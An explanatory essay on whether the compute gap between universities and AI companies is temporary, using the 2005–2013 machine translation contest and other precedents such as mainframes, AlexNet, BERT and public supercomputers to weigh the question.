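# The compute gap between universities and industry in machine learning, and whether it is temporary

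## What the dispute is about

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Much of its recent progress has come from giving larger models more data and more compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure compute in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta can buy far more compute than any university can. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) recall in *Choose Your Weapon* that around 2013 a researcher needed only a decent desktop computer and an internet connection to compete with the best. Since 2023 academics have argued over whether the gap shuts them out of the research that matters most and whether it will last.

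The argument grew loud in March 2023, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-4 and published almost nothing about how it had built it. Andriy Mulyar wrote on Twitter that his feed was "full of ph.d. students having an existential crisis". *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) quotes him and uses the term "scale crisis" for the wider phenomenon, in which state-of-the-art research had become so expensive that many people doubted whether small or publicly funded groups still had a role in it. The unease had been building since ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. A week after that release, somebody at a leading conference on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) asked whether it would be the last one, as Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled in an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025). Some doctoral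 students formed support groups. By April 2023, according to a professor cited in Interconnects' *Behind the curtain* (2023), all sorts of established researchers in the field were ready to leave and join or found companies.

The dispute mixes two fears among academic researchers. The first was that large models had made their work obsolete. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine that when he first tried GPT-3, he felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. The second was that interesting work remained but only companies could afford to do it. Access to compute is directly relevant to the second fear but only loosely to the first, because even a free supercomputer would not have saved a thesis on a problem that GPT-3 had just solved.

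In June 2023 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked President Biden to fund a national store of computing power and data for researchers. A 2024 Washington Post story, carried by ITPro Today, compared the 68 GPUs of Stanford's natural language processing group with the 350,000 that Meta planned to acquire. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most machine learning calculations. Meta's figure is about 5,000 times larger, though this compares one research group with a whole company that also has products to run. Li told Scientific American that federal investment in science had not grown for many years, while AI had become extremely resource-intensive.

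The dispute continues. In June 2026 the academics Yi Ma, Mengdi Wang and Pasquale Minervini argued over whether research without large compute is still possible. In September 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, another machine learning researcher, called the pessimism false, and John Thickstun agreed but added that the cost of entry had risen. The worry about obsolescence has also returned in a new form. The Information reported that researchers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul were asking what they should do if AI automates their own jobs. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton gave a talk there titled "What will be left for us to work on?" and told them not to worry. He argued that AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so researchers will spend more of their time on hypotheses and less on running experiments. If he is right about this division of labour, a small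 group will need fewer people but more money for running models, and the argument over compute will continue.

### What a university project uses

In a hypothetical project, a professor and three doctoral students own a server with eight GPUs. They want to know whether a chat model gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, and whether they can fix it.

Every such model begins with pre-training. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a word in a vast body of text. By the usual rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per word-piece, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion word-pieces takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. A single GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need 57 years, and the group's eight would need seven. Developers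 therefore spread the work over hundreds or thousands of GPUs and hire engineers to keep them working together. Universities are short of both GPUs and such engineers. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that doctoral students have to graduate within a few years on first-author papers, and most people on a large training run get neither an individual project nor a first-author paper.

So the group skips pre-training and downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, inspect and modify. A company or institute has already paid for the 57 GPU-years of pre-training.

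The next stage is post-training, which changes how a pre-trained model behaves. The students collect 10,000 medical questions in Swahili with good answers, at 500 word-pieces each, and train the model on them for three passes. This kind of post-training is called fine-tuning. It takes a millionth of the compute of the pre-training run, about half an hour on one GPU. The students will fail many times before they succeed, but a hundred failed attempts take only 50 GPU-hours. The expensive part is the time of the Swahili-speaking doctors who write the answers. Reinforcement learning, another kind of post-training, needs more compute. The model writes many answers to each question, a program or a person scores them, and the training program shifts the parameters towards the answers that scored well.

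Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. The model answers 2,000 test questions ten times each in two languages, both before and after the fine-tuning, which makes 80,000 answers. Generating them takes roughly as much computation as the fine-tuning did. Someone competent then has to judge whether the advice is good, and more GPUs can't replace that person unless the group first builds an automatic grader and shows that doctors agree with it.

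For this group, the compute gap hardly matters, provided somebody keeps releasing open-weight models good enough to be worth studying. It would become a serious obstacle if the students asked a slightly different question, such as whether more Swahili in the pre-training text would have prevented the problem. To answer that, they would have to pre-train at least two models and compare them. They could use very small models, but they would then have to argue that the result holds for large ones.

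### Three claims that people run together

The first claim is that academics cannot afford frontier research. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time of writing. Common replies are that the gap is temporary or that other bottlenecks matter more. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would most speed up a given kind of research, such as doctors' time in the Swahili project. Neither reply contradicts the claim about affordability. Academics may be unable to afford frontier research this year but able to afford it in 2035, and a shortage of graders can hold a project back whether or not the gap ever closes.

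"Frontier research" can mean building frontier models, studying them, or inventing methods that their builders later adopt. Beltagy was referring to building when he told Quanta Magazine that large language models are like the Large Hadron Collider, a huge and expensive artifact that experimental physics needs in order to advance. On studying models, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said in the same oral history that the barrier to entry had both fallen and risen. So little is understood about these systems that much useful work consists of prodding them, which takes a lot of compute but no deep knowledge of neural networks. Thickstun's 2026 proviso is similar.

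Saphra and colleagues hold that gains in efficiency usually carry over from small scale to large, so a method developed on a cheap machine can go straight into an industrial system. Their argument depends on how often this happens, and their own history of machine translation includes a decade of grammar-based methods that looked promising on small data but had no lasting effect on Google's system.

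### Three meanings of "temporary"

The word "temporary" hides a further ambiguity, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from it. Someone who calls the gap temporary may mean any of these:

- **The affordability wait is finite.** The affordability wait is the number of years until an academic budget can buy a capability that is at the frontier today.
- **The spending ratio shrinks.** The spending ratio is what a frontier developer spends on a training run divided by what an academic group can spend.
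- **The lag shrinks.** The lag is how many years ago the frontier stood where an academic group can train today.

A train and a walker leave the same station at noon along the same line, the train at 100 kilometres an hour and the walker at 5. At one o'clock the train is at kilometre 100, which the walker will reach 19 hours later, at eight the next morning. The walker will eventually reach every point the train passes, but keeps falling further behind. The distance between them, which stands for the spending ratio, grows from 95 kilometres at one o'clock to 190 at two. The lag also grows. At one o'clock the walker is where the train was 57 minutes earlier, and at two o'clock where it was 114 minutes earlier. The time the walker needs to reach the train's current position grows too, from 19 hours at one o'clock to 38 at two.

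Academics may one day be able to train today's frontier model, because the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, and still fall further behind industry every year. The gap will shrink only if industry slows down or someone gives academics more compute, as Li was asking Biden to do.

How much a finite wait matters depends on the research. A linguist studying how a network comes to represent grammar may be content with a five-year-old model. But someone who wants to find a dangerous flaw in a model while the public is using it would gain almost nothing from access five years later.

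An example from Saphra and colleagues shows how easily the meanings are confused. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seemed out of reach to many small academic laboratories at the time, and it now runs on a consumer laptop. This is decent evidence that the wait is finite, but it isn't evidence about the spending ratio or the lag, because the frontier has moved on since BERT. The example also concerns only running a model, and pre-training one takes vastly more compute.

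### Who holds what

Saphra and colleagues are the main optimists, though guarded ones. They accept that larger scale gives better results wherever data is plentiful. But they argue that disparities in scale are often transient, that data still limits many applications (most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no usable machine translation), and that nobody yet knows how to evaluate language models well. Their precedent is machine translation, where Google pulled far ahead in 2005 and an academic group regained the lead in 2013 on modest hardware. They say that this outcome was neither inevitable nor foreseeable, that many people worked for it, and that history does not always repeat. They also note that the compute behind large models has been doubling in less than a year, much faster than Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power about every two years. This is a problem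 for their argument, because the translation researchers relied on Moore's law to catch up.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, worry about what society loses while the gap lasts. They find that few of the teams building large models are now academic, and they expect universities to play a smaller part in developing and checking such models. If the people who understand a technology best all work for the companies that sell it, there is less outside criticism. They propose public computing facilities, with priority for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability and safety; structured access, which lets outsiders study a model under set conditions without receiving a copy; and third-party audits. They concede that academic research is more varied than industrial research and often does not need much compute. Neil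 Thompson of MIT, a co-author, put it more starkly in the Washington Post story on ITPro Today: people without the resources "are going to stop being able to participate".

Togelius and Yannakakis believe the gap is growing every year and ask what a professor should do about it. They acknowledge that they have tenure, and their advice is for more junior researchers. Their options range from giving up to joining a company, and each has a drawback. Small toy problems can prove a method's worth, but they impress fewer people, and language problems are hard to shrink beyond a certain point. Reusing an open model saves effort but limits the researcher to what that model has learned. A niche such as AI for video games, their own choice, gives researchers freedom but makes it harder to publish at the biggest conferences. Trying to scale anyway is mostly hopeless. They mention an OpenAI agent that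 learned to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, a single experiment that took 720 GPUs nine days and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A laboratory with 36 of the same GPUs would need 180 days even if nothing went wrong, and most experiments go wrong the first time.

*Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2023), from a laboratory at the University of Michigan, offers a more hopeful list of 14 research areas and 45 directions within them. Each direction had to be rich enough for a doctoral thesis, independent of paid services, and feasible on the computers that academic laboratories usually have. The list includes sign language, speech that switches between languages, and the way children acquire language with far less data than any model. It also includes multi-step reasoning, because language models often made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic, though this was largely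 no longer true by 2026. The weakness of choosing problems that scaling has not solved is that scaling may solve them three years later, while the student is still writing the thesis.

Saphra and colleagues have a different complaint, that neither list offers anything to a researcher who cares about the very problems large models are good at.

### What evidence could settle

Different parts of this dispute need different evidence. Historical cases can show that a gap like this can close, and how, but one such case does not show that these gaps usually close, so cases where the gap stayed open matter just as much. The wait, the ratio and the lag, which correspond to the three meanings of "temporary", can each be calculated from how fast frontier spending, academic budgets and the cost of a fixed capability are changing, but the results hold only as long as those trends do.

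Counts of models, papers and hardware can show whether academics have withdrawn from large-scale work, but they explain the reasons poorly because they don't distinguish a researcher who was priced out from one who preferred another subject. Surveys are better evidence of the reasons, but people report the shortages they notice, and someone who has never had a thousand GPUs may not know what they would have done with them.

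The most direct test of the claim that frontier research is unaffordable is whether a university group can get a result that matters for a few thousand dollars. However, successes are published more often than failures, and the published cost usually leaves out failed attempts. Testing the claim about other bottlenecks requires a field in which one can see what limited the work. Safety research is a good candidate because outsiders' independence is most valuable there, and because its studies differ so much in whether they needed a lot of compute, a reliable way to measure the result, or permission to look inside a company's model.

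## The machine translation precedent, 2005 to 2016

The claim that the compute gap is temporary rests mainly on one case, the contest to build large language models for machine translation. It began in 2005 with a talk by Franz Och at a workshop on parallel texts. Och had co-invented several of the field's standard methods, but he had published nothing new since joining Google in 2004. His results slide plotted translation accuracy against the number of training words. Accuracy kept rising as the number of words grew, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words using more than a thousand processor cores.

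Saphra and colleagues describe the aftermath as one of them remembered it 19 years later. Established academics expected funders to reject grant applications they had already submitted, doctoral students wondered whether their unfinished theses still had a point, and many people thought about leaving for industry or another field. The technical record is more reliable than this recollection, and it shows fairly exactly how Google got ahead and how academics caught up.

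### Why the language model could grow

Statistical machine translation, the dominant approach of the time, treats translation as a search for the most probable answer. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest P(e | f), the probability of e given f. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, rewrites this as

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every English candidate, so the program can ignore it. The translation model estimates P(f | e), which is how likely the French sentence is as a translation of the English one. The language model estimates P(e), which is how likely people are to write the English sentence, regardless of the French. For the French sentence "il a pris une décision", the translation model gives a higher value to "he took a decision" because "pris" usually corresponds to "took". The language model gives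 a higher value to "he made a decision" because people write that more often. If the second difference is larger than the first, the program outputs "he made a decision".

The two models need different training text. The translation model needs parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), a Google patent application, gives the example of United Nations proceedings, which are published in six languages. Parallel text is scarce. The largest French–English collection given to competitors in the main translation competition of 2013 had about 670 million English words, according to *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013). The language model needs only English, which is abundant on the web, so it was the only one of the two that Google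 could train on a trillion words.

### Google's trillion-word model

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram language model predicts each word from counts of such runs. To estimate the probability of "evening" after "on Friday", the program divides the number of times "on Friday evening" occurs in the training text by the number of times "on Friday" occurs. Most acceptable runs of words never occur in any given text, so simple division gives them, and every sentence that contains one, a probability of zero. Researchers call the remedy smoothing.

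The most popular kind, Kneser–Ney smoothing, takes a little probability from every run of words that occurred and shares it among those that did not. To do this well, the program must find how many different words come before each word. "Francisco" may be a common word, but it hardly ever follows anything except "San", so it should get little of the shared probability after other words. Gathering these figures takes several passes through all the counts. *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, a 2013 academic paper by Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, reports that Google needed 400 machines for two days to do this for 31 billion words.

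For its largest models Google used something much cruder. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in a research paper with the same title as the patent application, call it Stupid Backoff, because at first they thought that so simple a scheme could not possibly work. If a three-word run occurs in the text, its score is the plain ratio of counts. If it doesn't, the program drops the earliest word, scores the shorter run and multiplies by 0.4:

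- S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂), if w₁ w₂ w₃ occurs in the text
- S(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = 0.4 × S(w₃ | w₂), if it does not

If the two-word run is also missing, the program multiplies by 0.4 again and uses the frequency of the single word, count(w₃) / N, where N is the number of words in the text.

Suppose a text of a million words contains "on Friday" 200 times and "on Friday evening" 30 times. Then "evening" after "on Friday" scores 30/200 = 0.15. If "on Friday noon" never occurs, but "Friday" occurs 500 times and "Friday noon" 5 times, "noon" scores 0.4 × 5/500 = 0.004. If "parliament" occurs 100 times but never after "Friday", it scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 100/1,000,000 = 0.000016.

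The words that did follow "on Friday" already have scores that add up to 1, and every other word in the vocabulary adds to that total, so these scores are not probabilities. This does no harm in translation, where the program only has to compare candidates. Giving up true probabilities reduces training to little more than counting, which is easy to divide among machines. According to a conference slide by Heafield and colleagues, training on 1.8 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) took 1,500 machines one day. Brants and colleagues themselves give an upper limit of 2 trillion tokens and 300 billion distinct n-grams. They also found that Stupid Backoff came closer to the quality of Kneser–Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew, so the crude method was good enough for anyone with enough text.

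### What each doubling bought

Och's chart showed accuracy as a BLEU score, the field's usual automatic measure. BLEU compares a program's output with a human translation of the same text. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human translation, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

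Suppose a human translator wrote "the minister resigned on Friday evening" and the program wrote "the minister resigned on Friday night". Five of the six words match, as do four of the five pairs, three of the four triples and two of the three runs of four. The product of those shares is 1/3 and its fourth root is 0.76, so the sentence gets a BLEU score of 76, although "night" may be just as good as "evening". This is one reason BLEU works less well on single sentences and with only one human translation, as Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out. BLEU can also score a bad translation too highly. The University of Cambridge's *Speech and Language Processing Lecture 13* (2014) includes a translation that begins "London Financial Times Index Friday at closing newspaper" and scores 61. BLEU is more useful as an average over thousands of sentences. Most of the systems described below averaged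 around 30, and a reader would not notice a one-point difference in a single sentence.

Saphra and colleagues note that BLEU rises with the logarithm of the amount of training text, so each equal gain takes twice as much text as the last. We can estimate the size of that gain from figures in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (2014), by Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen. They built a system to translate English into Spanish, added a second language model trained on increasing amounts of web text, and tested each version on two sets of news stories.

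| Web text added | BLEU, 2012 test | BLEU, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million lines | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 100 million lines | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| 200 million lines | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 400 million lines | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| 800 million lines | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 1.3 billion lines | 37.7 | 32.0 |

Going from 50 million lines to 1.3 billion is a 26-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings. It raised the score by 1.4 points on one test and 0.5 on the other, or 0.3 and 0.1 points per doubling. These small gains may be slightly overstated, because Buck and colleagues could not rule out that some test sentences were in the web text.

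A group with a sixteenth of Google's text is four doublings behind, so if other language pairs behave similarly, it loses between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Careful work on the rest of the system can make up that deficit, so academics could match Google's quality at a much smaller scale.

### How academics caught up

For several years commercial systems led the public rankings for translation into English, where text was plentiful. Academics responded by sharing tools. Moses, a free translation toolkit released in 2007, let laboratories test ideas without first writing a whole system. Groups also collaborated, and the 2013 competition included joint entries from Munich, Edinburgh and Stuttgart. According to Saphra and colleagues, these efforts narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

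University researchers lacked a large language model, and what Google and Microsoft shared was no substitute for being able to train one. Google published n-gram counts from a trillion words in 2006, but left out every n-gram that occurred fewer than 40 times. Buck and colleagues explain that this made the counts useless for Kneser–Ney smoothing, which depends on the rare n-grams. Microsoft let researchers query one of its large models over the internet, but an attempt to use it to choose between candidate translations sent so many queries that the service went down several times.

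Meanwhile, researchers looked for ways to fit big models into small computers. *Very Large Language Models*, an online survey, lists several, including storing each probability less precisely and using data structures that save space but occasionally return a wrong answer. Many groups used their biggest model only at the end, to re-rank a short list of finished translations. KenLM, a free software library by Kenneth Heafield, was the tool that won out. Its first version, in 2011, stored a finished model compactly and looked up n-grams quickly. In 2013 Heafield and colleagues added a way to train models.

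Earlier academic tools kept all the n-grams in memory while training, so the memory of the largest machine set the size of the largest model. Heafield and colleagues moved the n-grams to disk. Disk space is cheap, but a disk is slow unless the program reads it straight through from beginning to end, so they sorted the n-grams in such a way that the program never had to jump about:

1. The program counts n-grams in memory until the memory is full, writes the sorted counts to disk, starts again, and finally merges the batches.
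2. It sorts the n-grams by their last words. All the runs that end in "Friday" are now next to each other, and one pass is enough to count how many different words come before "Friday".
3. It sorts them again by their opening words. "On Friday evening" now stands beside "on Friday morning", and one pass gives the total that each count must be divided by.
4. It sorts them by their last words once more and, in a final pass, combines the estimates for long runs with those for short ones.

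Heafield and colleagues trained a language model on 126 billion tokens of English web text, using sequences of up to five words, in 2.8 days on a single machine with 140 GB of memory. The memory their training procedure needs hardly grows with the amount of text. Google had earlier used 400 machines for two days to train a model with the same smoothing method on a quarter as much text.

Machine time per billion tokens had fallen from about 26 machine-days to 0.02 in six years, a factor of more than a thousand. Moore's law would account for a factor of eight. The comparison exaggerates the role of software, because a large server of 2013 was probably as powerful as several of Google's machines of 2007. Measured against Stupid Backoff, Google's faster but cruder method, the fall is only about fortyfold, and better hardware could explain much of it. The new software made the better method run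 in as little machine time as the crude one.

Using the model was harder than training it. Even after compression it took up 643 GB, and Heafield and colleagues had to copy it to a machine with a terabyte of memory to translate with it. They also used two American supercomputers that the National Science Foundation made available to researchers. Saphra and colleagues say the academics won on "modest hardware", which is fair for the training but understates what they needed for translation. Public computing of the kind Fei-Fei Li asked Biden for in 2023 helped to close this gap.

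### The 2013 competition

The translation task of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation settled the matter. Twenty-three institutions submitted 143 systems for translating news stories between English and five other languages. Most were universities, though the companies Yandex, PROMT and SAIC also took part. Google did not submit a system, but Bojar and colleagues themselves collected translations from three online services and three commercial packages and gave them anonymous labels such as ONLINE-B. Slides by Heafield and colleagues give Google exactly the same ranks as ONLINE-B in the three language pairs their team entered, so ONLINE-B was almost certainly Google Translate.

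Human judges ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, which produced about 943,000 comparisons between pairs of systems. A system's score is the probability that its translation beats that of a randomly chosen rival. To find out which differences were real, the organisers redrew the comparisons at random a thousand times and treated two systems as tied if the ranges of their ranks overlapped. The table gives the scores for translation into English.

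| Source language | Edinburgh with the large language model | Edinburgh's standard system | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.607 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| French | 0.638 | 0.604 | 0.591 |
| Spanish | 0.624 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| German | not entered | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Russian | not entered | 0.507 | 0.657 |

The system with the large model was the sole winner in Czech, French and Spanish, by a margin that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. These results support Saphra and colleagues' statement that an academic group "convincingly won" translation into English, but only for those three languages. ONLINE-B won German and Russian just as clearly. Heafield and colleagues didn't enter those two, so nobody knows how their model would have done.

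Edinburgh's standard system (middle column) did surprisingly well with a language model trained on only 7 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Google had used in 2007. It tied with ONLINE-B in French, came slightly behind in Czech, with overlapping ranks, and was clearly worse only in Spanish. Most of the catching up had therefore happened before Edinburgh added the large language model. Adding 126 billion tokens to the 7 billion raised BLEU by 0.8 points in each of the three languages, or about 0.2 points per doubling, which agrees with the estimate from English–Spanish.

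For Spanish, Google's translations had a higher BLEU score than Edinburgh's, 33.65 to 32.55, but the human judges preferred Edinburgh's. When the systems are this close, whether the university has caught up depends on the measure used.

There are two reasons to discount the result somewhat. The test consisted of news stories, and the organisers supplied large amounts of news text for training, while Google Translate had to handle whatever its users typed in. A free public service also has to answer at once, while a research group can let a terabyte machine run for as long as it likes. Google's engineers might well have won all five languages if they had built a system for the competition, but the academics did beat the system that the public was using.

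The 126 billion tokens were about a sixteenth of the 2 trillion that Google had trained on in 2007, so performance converged before scale did. Scale had nearly converged by 2014, when Buck and colleagues removed the repeated lines from three public crawls of the web (about 80 per cent of the English text) and kept 975 billion tokens. They trained an English model on this text and released it for free. The model takes up 5.6 terabytes and has just over 500 billion distinct n-grams, which is more than Google's 2007 model had, though it was trained on about half as much text. Academics were therefore about seven years behind in scale, but this did little damage because four or five doublings of the training text improved translation so little.

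### Neural networks replace the method

The parity did not last, because within three years researchers had stopped building systems of this kind. An n-gram model uses only the last few words, however much text it is trained on. Neural networks have no such fixed limit. A few researchers had used them in translation systems since 2006, but the idea attracted little interest for almost a decade.

Hardware changed this. Chip makers had relied on smaller transistors needing proportionally less power, and when that stopped being true they turned to chips with many simple processors working in parallel. GPUs are chips of this kind, and they happen to suit neural networks very well. In 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom revived an old design in which one network turns the source sentence into a list of numbers and another writes the translation from those numbers. The combined network estimates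 P(e | f) directly, so it doesn't need a separate translation model and language model. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho (who also co-wrote the Saphra paper) and Yoshua Bengio then added attention, which lets the second network look back at the relevant source words each time it writes a word. Neural systems soon swept the annual competitions, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues write that research on the statistical method "quickly faded".

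A lead in scale can lose its value when the method changes, which is good news for academics today. Google's counts of hundreds of billions of n-grams were of little use to a neural network, and small groups without a large n-gram model could work on the new method from the start. But the new method could also use far more compute than the old one, which opened a second gap. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, came out of translation research at Google in 2017.

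### How far the analogy holds

Academics caught up in translation partly because Google stopped extending its lead. According to Saphra and colleagues, scaling to the first trillion words had been easy because the computing power already existed and nobody had yet used it. After that, each small gain required doubling the spending on hardware or waiting for hardware to improve. Well-funded researchers found quicker gains elsewhere, while academics were able to wait. By 2013, Heafield and colleagues report, Google was training a smoothed model for its voice search on 230 billion words, much less text than it had used in 2007.

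If Google had instead doubled its training text every year, it would have had 128 trillion tokens by 2013, a thousand times what Heafield and colleagues used. At 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU points per doubling, the six extra doublings would have added 0.6 to 1.8 points. Edinburgh's lead over Google was 1.05 points in Czech and 0.75 in French, so continued scaling would quite possibly have kept Google ahead, though at 64 times the cost. Google would also have run out of text, since three crawls of the web yielded less than a trillion distinct tokens of English.

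Today's leading companies have not stopped, although their returns are diminishing too. Saphra and colleagues reproduce a chart in which a neural language model's error falls with the logarithm of the training data, much as BLEU rose on Och's slide. But diminishing returns stop a company only when the next step costs more than it brings in. N-gram models were rarely products in themselves. Google used them in a free translation service, where a gain of a fifth of a BLEU point probably earned it nothing. Today the language model is the product, and customers pay more for a better one. Companies would slow down only if costs outran revenue or if something like text or electricity ran short, and the translation case doesn't help predict when that might happen.

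A second difference is the amount of computation the followers need. Training an n-gram model means counting and sorting, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. For a neural model, it also grows with the number of parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 175 days on one modern GPU to train on the 126 billion tokens that Heafield and colleagues processed in 2.8 days on a 2013 server. Efficient sorting made the old method practical on one machine. Today's researchers have also found many ways to save compute, but companies use them too and put the saved compute into larger models.

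Google was also more forthcoming than OpenAI was about GPT-4. Two years after Och's talk, Brants and colleagues published their formula, training set-up and model sizes, so academics knew what they were trying to match.

Saphra and colleagues grant that the first gap did not have to close, but they see a similar course taking shape. They mention start-ups that sell cheap training, collaborations between institutions that build public models, and a growing community working on efficiency. These are good counterparts to Moses, the joint entries and KenLM. But they are all efforts by followers, and closing the gap in translation also required Google to lose interest in larger models.

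## Other precedents, including gaps that did not close

Translation is the optimists' best case, but researchers have run short of expensive equipment or data many times, and those shortages ended differently or not at all. The table lists eight cases, with approximate dates because people rarely agree on when a gap opened or closed.

| Case | What was scarce | How long the gap lasted | What ended it | Who paid |
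|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | Computers that one laboratory could own | About 1950 to 1980 | Minicomputers, then personal computers | Everyone who bought a small computer |
| Particle accelerators | Machines too costly for one university | Since the 1950s for a single university | Shared national and international laboratories | Governments |
| US university supercomputers | The fastest scientific computers | 1972 to about 1986 | Publicly funded centres | Federal government, with states and companies |
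| Machine translation | Very large n-gram models | 2005 to 2013 | Efficient software, and Google's waning interest in scale | Universities and public funders |
| Google's image network | Thousands of processor cores | 2012 to 2013 | GPUs | Video gamers, indirectly, and Stanford |
| BERT | Hardware to train and run it | 2018 to 2021 for running it | Google's release of the model, and better laptops | Google and laptop buyers |
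| Search-engine query logs | Records of what people search for | Since 2006 | Nothing so far | Nobody |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | Factories for the newest chips | Since about the 1980s | Nothing so far | Chip companies, for their own use |

### Cheaper hardware

People who expect academics to catch up in AI often compare today's giant models with mainframes, the room-sized computers that whole universities shared in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers submitted programs on punched cards and might wait until the next day for the results. In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling a smaller machine, the PDP-8, for about $18,000, which a laboratory could pay for from a grant. Personal computers followed in the late 1970s. *Supercomputers* (1986), a background paper for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reported that by the mid-1980s a desktop computer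 had the power that only mainframes had offered years before.

Gordon Bell, who designed several of Digital's early computers, later kept a Microsoft Research page of his writings on high-performance computing, *Supercomputing & The CyberInfrastructure*. It includes the advice to wait for Moore's law to provide a less expensive machine and to invest in software tools and research. This is good advice for anyone who can wait to answer their research question.

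While small computers were spreading through university departments, American academics had a severe shortage of supercomputers, the fastest machines available. In 1982 a university physicist could have a personal computer on the desk and still have no way to run a simulation that was routine at a weapons laboratory. Academics had gained access to mainframe-level power, but they were as far as ever from having the fastest machines. The mainframe analogy therefore supports the claim that universities can eventually afford a given level of computing power, but it gives no reason to expect the ratio of industry to university spending to shrink.

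The catch-up was much faster for Google's image network. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford described a neural network with a billion connections that had learned to respond to faces and cats from ten million unlabelled YouTube stills. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford and the chip company Nvidia trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three machines, each with several GPUs. The second team was not made up entirely of industry outsiders, since Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped to start Google's neural network project, was an author of both papers.

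It also came slightly late. In September 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto had won the leading image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a network of about 60 million parameters that learned from labelled pictures. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 for the runner-up. They had trained it in six days on two graphics cards. The blogger tamim1089 notes in *AI is Dead, and We Have Killed It* that anyone could buy these cards in a shop. By the time Coates and colleagues had made the billion-connection network affordable, the field was copying AlexNet and had largely lost interest in the older design. The Toronto researchers had overtaken Google with a different method and a network about a sixteenth of the size, and Google bought their company six months after the competition.

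BERT is a weaker precedent than it looks. By the time of the 2021 laptop demonstration that Saphra and colleagues cite, OpenAI had built GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger version of BERT. Google had also released BERT's parameters from the start, so academics could fine-tune the model long before they could afford to train one like it. The free release helped them more than cheaper hardware did, but it was Google's choice. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters.

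In all these cases the hardware that helped academics came from a mass market in which the leading laboratories were not competing for supply. Businesses paid for the development of small computers, and gamers paid for the development of GPUs. Now AI companies are the main customers for the most powerful GPUs, and academics have to buy the same chips from the same supplier. In 2026 lecture slides, John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, put the growth in AI's demand for computation at fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. Companies make up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. In a 2026 newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relayed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that compute may become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, because AI systems will be so productive that their owners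 bid up the price. This is a forecast, and chip makers would have a strong incentive to expand production. But if Patel is even partly right, waiting could leave academics worse off, which did not happen to those who waited for cheaper mainframes.

Some of the best hardware isn't for sale. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) contrasts the present with the rise of the microprocessor, when anyone could buy any chip. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design their own AI chips, and the largest clusters and newest generations are often open only to their internal teams and a few commercial partners. Universities can still buy or rent very good chips, so this affects the lag more than the affordability wait.

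A new method could cut the need for hardware, as AlexNet did. Glenn Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) traces the race to build bigger supercomputers to GPT-4, which seemed to confirm that a massive machine would yield a massive leap in quality. Doing without giant supercomputers would help universities only if AI also needed less computation in total. Otherwise, companies could do the same work on many smaller machines, which universities can't afford either. A new method can also end up using more compute than the old one, as happened in translation.

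### Public purchase

During the 1950s and 1960s the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, helped them buy the best computers available. The universities' supercomputer shortage began when the NSF ended this funding in 1972. At about the same time, IBM stopped offering them generous discounts. Ten years later the mathematician Peter Lax chaired a panel on the consequences. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) noted that the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, had not reached any American campus, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one.

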